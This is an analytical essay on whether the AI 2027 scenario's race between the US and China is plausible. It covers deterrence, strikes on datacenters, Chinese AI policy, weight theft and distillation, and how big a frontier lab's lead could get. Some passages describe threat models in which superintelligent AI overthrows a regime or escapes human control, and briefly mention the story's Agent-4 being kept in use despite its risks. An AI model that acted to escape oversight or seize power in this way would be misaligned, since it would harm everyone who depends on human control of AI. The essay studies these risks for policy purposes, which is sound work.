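States have often gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. The first is that superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief lowers p in the inequality, but the paper adds that leaders who don't believe in superintelligence will also underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

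Disbelief may well be the best explanation of why no real government has bombed a datacenter to stop an AI project. (Whether Beijing holds the beliefs these scenarios assume is a separate question.) But disbelief can't explain why the General Secretary in *AI 2027* holds back, because he expects American AI to be capable of overthrowing him. That belief makes an attack attractive, so the scenario needs some other reason for his restraint.

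The leader of the losing side might lose less than he fears. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles so well that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly holds that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the US, given American nuclear deterrence. If China's deterrent is equally safe, losing the race would be a serious setback but not the end of the state. Reducing L from 100 to 30 in the first example lowers the threshold from 30 to 9, and few wars between great powers would do so little damage.

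This reply works better against Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence could let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, than against *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary specifically fears regime change. Warheads deter an invasion, but it is hard to see how he could use them against an AI that turned his own officials and citizens against him. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

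A rival might also fail to see the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues note that outsiders can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often imprecise or wrong. A training run that produces a slightly better chatbot may look much like one that starts an intelligence explosion. Some critics, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think Hendrycks and his coauthors would have to change MAIM before it could meet the conditions for deterrence. The obvious first change would be to define a clear line, so that companies know what they have to avoid.

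Poor visibility can also make an attack more likely. The US invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq didn't have. A government that can't see its rival's project may assume the worst even when the project is going badly. China can see unusually well for most of *AI 2027*, and it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy. After that, its leaders know roughly how fast OpenBrain was moving but can't learn that it has slowed down. That could raise p as easily as lower it.

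### What a strike could destroy

A first strike would be much harder for China than for America. OpenBrain's computers are on campuses spread across the US and linked by fiber. China has put about 60 percent of its AI compute in one development zone, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its leaders did this for security, and it has helped DeepCent keep hackers out, but it also gives the Pentagon a single site to bomb.

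In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, and China has 10 percent. If China somehow destroyed a third of America's compute, the Americans would still have about 47 percent of the original world total. If they retaliated by destroying Tianwan, China would be left with 4 percent. America's advantage would have grown from seven to one to nearly twelve to one, so China would have started a war and fallen further behind. In terms of the inequality, retaliation both lowers q and raises W. *AI 2027* never gives this reason for China's restraint, but it follows from the story's own numbers and is better than the reasons the story gives.

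Taiwan looks like an easier target, but timing is a problem there too, because an invasion would take months to affect a race that is nearly over. In the story, the world's stock of AI chips doubles in about a year. If Taiwan's factories stopped in August 2027, American companies would have perhaps an eighth less compute in November than otherwise. They would keep all the chips they already had, and Agent-4 would still be making a year's progress every week.

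The same invasion would have done far more in mid-2026. Party members do raise it then, along with a blockade, but the General Secretary has only just begun to take AGI seriously. By the time he fears it enough to order a move against Taiwan, it is too late for one to change the outcome. This timing makes his inaction easier to believe, but it depends on how fast the story moves. If progress were five times slower, a frightened China would have years in which cutting off the chips could work.

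Critics of MAIM often object that sabotage only delays a project. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Peter Wildeford and Delaney titled their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

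Delay is worth more in a close race than it was in Iran's case. China is two months behind, so three lost months at OpenBrain would put DeepCent in front. A delay could also give diplomats time to reach an agreement. But for sabotage to work, China would have to lose less time to American retaliation than OpenBrain lost, and in the story China loses more from the hacking. China needs sabotage most when it is furthest behind, which is also when its hackers are most outclassed. This is a serious problem for using MAIM to restrain a leader that has already pulled ahead, though less serious if the threat starts early.

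Hendrycks and his coauthors have a partial answer, because some of the means they list, such as a missile strike on a datacenter, don't depend on having the better AI. They also want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, and to build datacenters far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as better than the alternatives. Even if they are right, deterrence could still fail to stop OpenBrain.

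### War between nuclear powers

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Past cases support their view. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. The US did not attack the Soviet program in the 1940s, when it had the only atomic bombs, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's program and decided against it.

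Leaders have accepted a high risk of nuclear war to prevent a smaller change in the balance of power than these scenarios describe. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which President Kennedy reportedly said the chance of war had been between one in three and even. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk over AI if its rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

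The inequality shows roughly how much risk China's leaders might accept. Suppose the conventional damage from a limited strike is 10, and that losing the race and nuclear war would each be as bad for them as 100. With a threshold of 30, they could accept up to a 20 percent chance of nuclear war. If nuclear war would be three times as bad as losing, the limit falls to just under 7 percent. These numbers are again invented, but anyone who thinks nuclear weapons would deter a strike has to assume either that a strike is quite likely to end in nuclear war or that such a war would be much worse for the leaders than losing the race.

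Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk might look acceptable because the attack could be limited. An adversary might use hackers or conventional weapons and expect the US, which also wants to avoid a nuclear war, to respond in kind. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and used them to damage strategic bombers at several airbases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This gives the idea some support, but the two countries were already at war, so Ukraine had much less to lose by attacking than China would.

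Datacenters have also become military targets. According to Georgia Tech, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces hit a state-run bank's datacenter in Tehran on 11 March 2026, and Iranian state media said Iranian forces had attacked an Oracle datacenter in Dubai on 2 April. Iran also bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. A Chinese general could cite these attacks as precedents, but they all took place in a war that had already begun, and none of the datacenters was in a country with nuclear weapons.

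### What the Stokes report recommends

In September 2026 newspapers covered a real version of this debate. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was one of several articles about *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, a former White House staffer now at CNAS, wrote the study, which assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists.

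Its recommendations don't include bombing anything. It advises the government to rehearse the decision in an exercise, so that officials learn when and how they might step in to keep China from getting AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, along with diplomatic channels with China and better ways of tracking progress toward AGI.

Stokes wants officials to examine strikes, which could come before China has AGI, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, quotes the study as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what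 intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Headlines that used the word "consider" were accurate in the sense that he wants strikes studied, but they misled any reader who took them to mean that he favored an attack.

Stokes is asking what America should do if it finds itself in China's position in *AI 2027*. An established think tank wants the government to study strikes on a nuclear power, which makes it harder to believe that the story's hawks in Beijing would talk only about Taiwan. But CNAS also gives reasons for restraint. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which lowers L, and that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it hard to know when to act.

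The reaction in China was mostly about W. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that Beijing should treat a strike on its datacenters as a declaration of war, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news portal. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and datacenters in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the US itself. He said he was trying to prevent a war by convincing Americans that an attack would bring them heavy losses. Hu no longer runs the paper and doesn't speak for the government, but an American planner could hardly assume that Beijing would be more forgiving. In the US, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that it would be reckless to attack datacenters over how China might someday use them.

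### Threats short of war

In 1962 Kennedy's advisers gave him options that included air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade, which raised the risk of war without starting one, and then negotiated. The Soviet Union removed its missiles, and the US promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey.

The General Secretary could similarly blockade Taiwan, or threaten to unless the US agrees to a pause. Party members suggest a blockade in mid-2026, and both countries move forces around the island in February 2027, but the story never shows him using either to get a treaty. In the race ending he offers concessions instead, and the President, who is winning, has no reason to accept them. In the slowdown ending, China makes only "vague threats" in February 2028. The President decides to race anyway, reasoning that China may not fight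 and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war goes nuclear.

A President who expects to bargain once a war has started might also bargain to avoid one. Suppose that a blockade has a 30 percent chance of winning a pause that averts the loss, and a 10 percent chance of starting a war with a harm of 100. With p at 0.6, the blockade has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18 and an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it is better than doing nothing even though an outright attack might not be. China could carry it out, and its leaders have already considered it. The White House might respond by bombing Tianwan or by racing even harder, and a critic would have to show that neither is likely. Still, this is a stronger objection to *AI 2027* than the claim that China would bomb American datacenters, because it only requires the General Secretary to take the kind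 of risk Kennedy took in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

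## Whether China would see the stakes and race as written

A Chinese leader would risk a blockade over AI only if he believed that American superintelligence could end his rule. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* begins to take that danger seriously in mid-2026. That date has now passed, so readers can compare him with actual Chinese officials.

Beliefs about those officials already shape the American debate. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America has to slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The last step is a claim about Chinese intentions. He adds that people in the AI industry regularly tell him they aren't China experts and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

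### How China wakes up in the scenarios

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China centralizes its AI work in stages after the General Secretary gives in to his party's hawks. Chinese companies first share ideas, then by the end of 2026 also share weights and divide up tasks. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, which soon uses almost half of China's AI compute. More than 80 percent of new chips go to the site at Tianwan, rising to over 90 percent by the end of the year.

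China's intelligence agencies then have to decide when to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they can do it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. If they steal Agent-1 immediately, they get a weaker model, but if they wait, they may be locked out. They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why an all-out Chinese effort could succeed. He thinks Chinese factories can already make good enough chips, though Huawei's offer only a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. He considers electricity more important than chips, and in a decade China added roughly as much generating capacity as the US has in total. He expects American labs to develop better algorithms, an advantage equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times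 larger, but to lose that advantage through poor security.

Aschenbrenner briefly considers that Beijing might be incompetent, or might decide that AI threatens the Party and stifle it with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it". He expects the Party to take note once AI begins to automate software engineering, AI revenue surges and companies reach valuations of $10 trillion. He compares China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out but was competing hard a year and a half later.

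### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping gave his most prominent speech on AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the Chinese text (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*), he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of economic growth. He said AI should be a trustworthy tool and must always stay under human control, and asked for timely measures to prevent a loss of control. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

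A leader planning a secret crash program might give the same speech, so plans that direct Chinese officials' work are better evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore" development paths for it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

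Translation adds to the confusion because the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose AI". An official who promises to develop it may mean a tool with many uses rather than a machine smarter than people.

The language changed on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it didn't call for a slowdown.

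Chinese companies talk about recursive self-improvement with more enthusiasm. Zhipu, one of the leading labs, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

The claim that nobody important in China thinks about an intelligence explosion is therefore out of date. But *Qiushi* described one as a danger to humanity, whereas the General Secretary in the story fears it because America might get there first. An official could believe an intelligence explosion would endanger humanity without fearing that America might get there first, and Beijing's actions fit that view better than they fit the story.

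### What Beijing has done

Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize compute, which any serious state project to build AGI would need. Later events also suggest that no such move is under way. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, a Beijing startup, ran short of computing capacity within three days of unveiling Kimi K3 in July. It stopped taking new subscriptions but still planned to publish the model's weights so that other organizations could run the model on their own machines. In November it published the weights of a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

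By that month in *AI 2027*, DeepCent's collective is absorbing China's AI companies and receiving around 90 percent of the country's new chips. A government trying to win a race for superintelligence would hardly let one of its best labs give its strongest model to the Americans. Yet *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, proudly presented Kimi K3 as part of a "China team". So the forecast that China would begin nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026 looks wrong so far. Releasing models openly also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users whom Moonshot lacks the chips to serve. Beijing might end the practice if a Chinese lab took the lead.

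Spending differs at least as much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. This gap is weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems, because Chinese firms have less capital and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Even a government fully convinced of the danger might be unable to match those sums.

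When Washington agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, China at first refused them, as a commenter noted under the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race*. A leader who expected 2027 to be the decisive year would have taken every chip on offer, as the General Secretary in *AI 2027* does when he relies on smugglers. Refusing them makes sense if the aim is to give Huawei customers and be independent of American suppliers in the 2030s. China may well be competing hard, but on a schedule that makes no sense if *AI 2027* is right about the timing.

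### Whether they would change their minds

Forecasters can answer all this by saying that Beijing doesn't yet see how much is at stake. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, finds this answer in the AI Futures Project's FAQ for its 2026 plan, which suggests that the Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate the importance of AGI or superintelligence but will once the stakes are evident. He objects that this treats disagreement as an "information deficit", as if anyone who saw the same facts would reach the same conclusion. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that exposes their research, limits their military and weakens the Party's control.

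Friedman is criticizing a plan that needs China to cooperate, but his objection applies equally to stories in which China races. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* has to believe that AI can automate AI research, that whoever does this first will dominate everyone else, and that a crash program is China's best response. Impressive new models are good evidence only for the first belief. A Politburo that held the first belief could reject the second because it trusts China's nuclear deterrent. It could also accept the second and reject the third, because a race would favor the country with several times as much compute, or might produce an AI that the Party couldn't control.

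Aschenbrenner at least names signs that should alert the Party, so his version can be checked. Two of them have appeared. Models now do much of the work of software engineers, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. They also judged that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic that money. Chinese officials can therefore see the technology working in their own country's companies. Five months after Kimi K3 appeared, they have published a warning in *Qiushi* but have not visibly started a crash program. This is some evidence for Friedman's view, though Aschenbrenner's other signs, such as the $10 trillion valuations, may matter more to politicians than software does.

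In Friedman's account, the Party still sees technological self-reliance as essential to its regime's security, and its policy includes mobilizing resources nationwide. A government with those priorities could build an enormous AI industry without believing anything in *AI 2027*. In a crisis, a Party that wants independence would keep building, whereas one that expects to lose everything within months might attack.

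### Stealing weights or copying answers

*AI 2027* places the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, so the prediction could still come true. Chinese companies have meanwhile found an easier way to learn from American models, called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

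Distillation costs little and is much less risky than breaking into a guarded datacenter, which could bring American retaliation. It also yields less, because the copied model learns to produce similar answers without gaining all of the original's abilities, and its owner still has to pay for training. China's own innovations matter too, since DeepSeek has published advances in designing efficient models.

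The more important limit on distillation is that it requires access to the model. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use, so by February 2027 a Chinese company could no longer learn from OpenBrain's best model by asking it questions. Stealing the weights would then become worth the risk. The scenario's theft is therefore easier to believe than the record so far suggests, provided that American labs do stop releasing their best models. If they keep selling access, China's spies have less reason to use their one chance at theft.

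Espionage by individuals is already well established. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips. But it takes far less skill for an employee to copy documents than for a team to remove several terabytes of weights from a defended server, so Ding's case supports Aschenbrenner's prediction about stolen research more than it supports the theft of Agent-2.

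### Three months behind

China also has to be losing the race to feel desperate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same score in early September.

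Part of that lag is the time since Kimi's release, when the gap was 64 days. The same measure gives 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release in July and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but China clearly isn't falling further behind on this measure. Other estimates are similar. A Mozilla report put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Recorded Future (2025) estimated three to six months in May 2025.

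Raschka notes that American labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the same point about R1, which they thought was further behind than its release date suggested because OpenAI had worked on the rival model for months. In their story, China is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. If American labs keep new models private for about three months, that forecast was nearly right.

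*Why America Wins*, a 2025 reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to readers who thought the story underrated China, explains why the group expected China to stay behind. It estimated that the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. But American chips are spread over many companies. If China put 10 percent of the world's chips into one project, and the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent, the American advantage would shrink from five to one to between 1.5 and two to one, leaving China only three to six months behind.

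The AI Futures Project thinks talent wouldn't close the gap, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of the intelligence explosion, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 makes research only 25 times faster. By this reasoning, it would hardly matter if China had two to four times as many good researchers as America.

This argument makes the close race in *AI 2027* less plausible, because that race depends on China centralizing, which it hasn't done. The AI Futures Project thought DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, so a single Chinese company would face a disadvantage of five to one or worse. Without a national project or stolen weights, China ought to be much more than two months behind when the Oversight Committee votes. The committee could then slow down without losing its lead, and fear of DeepCent would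 no longer be a good reason to keep using Agent-4.

Critics can reply that Chinese labs have stayed within a few months of the frontier without centralizing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with fewer chips can still train a competitive one. But it can't try as many approaches or serve as many customers. An intelligence explosion would use compute mostly for experiments and for running AI researchers, where China is weakest, and it would happen inside companies whose models no one could distill. The present gap in released models is therefore a poor predictor of the gap during an explosion.

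A lag of the same number of months would also matter more as AI research sped up. In the story, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25-fold in August 2027, so a three-month lag equals about six years of progress at the old pace. A General Secretary who is comfortable with a three-month lag today could be terrified of it then, but only if he understood what was happening inside a secretive American company. Until he did, he would see Chinese models arriving two or three months after American ones and would have no reason to take desperate measures.

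The AI Futures Project says that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion does not happen until the 2030s, because by then it may make large numbers of its own chips. It thinks strict enforcement of export controls could delay that level of production until the late 2030s. The writers' median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027 when they published the story, so the frightened, chip-short China that *AI 2027* depicts belongs to the early part of their forecast range.

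### Whether race talk creates the rival it describes

Richard Hanania, who writes about politics, accepted Aschenbrenner's short timeline for the sake of argument and still worried about his essay, *Situational Awareness*. He points out that Chinese governments have often taken ideas from the West, including communism itself and the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy. He thinks officials commonly follow a "logic of appropriateness", doing what others in their position do rather than calculating what would make their country stronger, as theorists expect. If the essay convinced Washington that AI was above all a matter of national security, Beijing would pick up the idea from Washington, even if Xi never read the essay.

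Hanania's example is gene editing. Some Americans expected China to breed cleverer children to get ahead, but after the scientist He Jiankui made the first gene-edited babies, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Hanania thinks China held back because no other country was treating genetic enhancement as a contest. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because China has had a plan to lead the world in AI since 2017 and never had one for genetic enhancement. Beijing already considered AI important before Aschenbrenner wrote about it, though it may not have seen AI as a decisive weapon until someone described it that way.

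Other critics reach a similar conclusion through securitization theory, which holds that a problem becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees, making extraordinary measures acceptable. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change, and found that great powers tended to fail when they put national survival ahead of humanity's. Aschenbrenner says his main claim about a government project is descriptive, but securitization theory implies that describing AI as a fight for national survival helps bring that fight about.

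Some Americans have had other reasons to describe a race. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead, and opponents of a 2024 California safety bill used the same argument. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, compares such claims to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. The claims about China could be true even if they are useful to companies, but the missile warnings shaped policy for years despite being false.

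Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a warning. In 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance, who had read it, whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He took the idea of a pause seriously, as the writers wanted, but he doubted it because of the same race that takes up most of their plot.

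How much such talk matters depends on how much China would gain by racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, suppose China thinks the US will hold back with probability p. If China holds back, its payoff is 10 if the US does too and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 10p. If China races, its payoff is 2 if the US holds back and 1 if the US races too, so its expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p). China should therefore hold back if p is above 1/9, and the US would have to sound almost certain to race before China joined in. But if the payoff from racing alone is 9.5, because the winner gets a decisive advantage, the threshold rises to 2/3, and a few belligerent speeches could be enough to make China race. Writers who persuade both governments that superintelligence will be decisive therefore make the race they warn about more likely.

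Chinese advocates of safety have already felt some of this effect. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which says the US is in a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. In September 2026 Chinese experts described both American calls to slow AI down and the opposition to them as attempts to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report based on *Global Times*.

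Imitation on the scale that Hanania feared hasn't happened. An American commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and two years later China has no visible equivalent. American vocabulary, however, has reached China quickly. When Trump began to talk about "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to his use of the term, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported. *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion less than two months later.

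## Whether AI companies and their staff would play their parts

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's success depends on a lot of cooperation from the rest of its industry. Its American competitors stay three to nine months behind, lobby for regulation too late and, in the slowdown ending, hand over most of their compute. OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, and only one employee goes to the press. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects even more cooperation, with the leading labs merging into a single project.

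Critics have questioned several of these choices. In 2026, real companies faced some of the same decisions, including whether to release a dangerous model and whether to slow down while ahead.

### One leader or several

Max Harms thought the scenario was too quick to assume one leading company instead of an ecosystem of competitors racing each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. They added that the intelligence explosion would go so fast that a small lead in time would become a big gap in capabilities.

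The plot depends on the same company, OpenBrain, staying in the lead. It does so partly by concentrating on AI that speeds up AI research, which makes its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026. It also has 20 percent of the world's compute, much more than any one rival. The five labs that hand over their compute contribute an average of 6 percent each.

The real lead has been less stable. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race and beating OpenAI at its own game. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A gap that small is near the bottom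 of the scenario's range, and it looks more like Harms's group of close competitors than OpenBrain and its followers. The writers' case therefore depends on their claim that whoever is ahead when the explosion starts will pull away.

### What a two-month lead is worth

In August 2027, OpenBrain does research at 25 times the normal speed, so a lab two months behind it is 50 months, or more than four years, behind by ordinary standards.

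This calculation overstates the gap, because OpenBrain was slower two months earlier. Its research speed was 4 times normal in March. If that speed grew by the same percentage every month, it was about 12 times normal in June, and OpenBrain made about 35 months of ordinary progress between June and August. The error is larger for longer lags. For a six-month lag, multiplying by 25 gives 150 months, but adding up the progress month by month gives about 60.

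Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that only about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms, with the other half coming from more compute. If both labs add compute at the ordinary rate, a two-month lead gives the leader 35 months of algorithmic progress but only two months of progress from compute. That averages to about 18 months of overall progress, which is still a big gap, though much less than four years.

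Steve Newman, who writes about AI, doubts that research could speed up so much. He bases his objection on Amdahl's law, by which a process can become at most 1/s times as fast if a fraction s of the work has to run at the old speed. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the limit is 10, so a two-month lead yields at most 20 months of algorithmic progress at the old pace. If three tenths can't be sped up, the lead yields less than seven months.

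Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*. He argued that if an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, there are no tasks that only people can do. Compute for experiments could still run short, but he thought choosing experiments better might make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He extrapolated from a guess that the best employees use compute perhaps ten times as well as typical ones, so the estimate is quite uncertain.

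Even a large lead helps a company only if it can use the lead before rivals catch up. A lab two months behind OpenBrain on the same path reaches OpenBrain's August position in October. OpenBrain can't legally attack its American competitors, so it would have to use those two months to win their customers or persuade the government to act against them, and in the story it has already won over the President.

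### How a lead leaks away

These calculations assume that the trailing labs learn nothing from the leader. In the story, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough for one person to explain to another, and in May 2027 its employees still go to parties and live with people from other AI companies. A gap of 35 months would shrink to about 18 if half of OpenBrain's advances reached a rival with little delay, and to seven if four fifths did. A thief who copied the weights would get nearly everything at once but would still need chips to run the model.

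Releasing a model also helps rivals because they can use it in their own work. Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain sells to the public in July, is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Suppose a trailing lab is 35 months of ordinary progress behind and moves at 4 times the ordinary speed. It needs almost nine months to reach the leader's current position. If thousands of rented copies of Agent-3-mini raise its speed to 10 times the ordinary speed, it needs three and a half months. OpenBrain could forbid competitors to use its model this way, but it would have trouble telling their programming from other customers'.

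A short lead becomes a big gap only if the leader sells little and few of its secrets leak. AI 2027 needs OpenBrain's secrecy to defend its assumption of a single leader.

In its July 2026 introduction to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project conceded Harms's point that the competition will be close, writing that it did not expect whoever "wins the race" to have much of a lead. But it also warned that a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences "for some months". The two statements are compatible if the winner is about three months ahead. The AI Futures Project no longer expects the leader to have plenty of time to spend on safety, but it still expects one company to be alone in the lead for long enough to be dangerous.

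### Keeping the best model in-house

Harms also expected companies to release models as good as Agent-3 instead of keeping them internal. This partly happens in the story. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 after competitors match its previous model, and Agent-3-mini in July 2027 after rivals' products approach what OpenBrain had in January. Commercial pressure drives both releases, but the rivals are so far behind that it takes months to build. If three companies were a few weeks apart, one that held back would lose customers much sooner.

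In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

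Commercial pressure therefore didn't stop a leading lab from restricting its best model, but the restriction lasted only about two months. Anthropic also announced the model, whereas the public first hears of Agent-4 from a newspaper. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. If that pause lasts, Anthropic will look more like OpenBrain, which also cites its model's dangers when it withholds Agent-2.

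OpenBrain has another reason to withhold Agent-2, since it wants to concentrate on using the model for AI research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The policy is an experiment and the wait is short, but OpenBrain has no such rule. If it waited 14 days at its September speed of 50 times normal, it would lose about two years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate.

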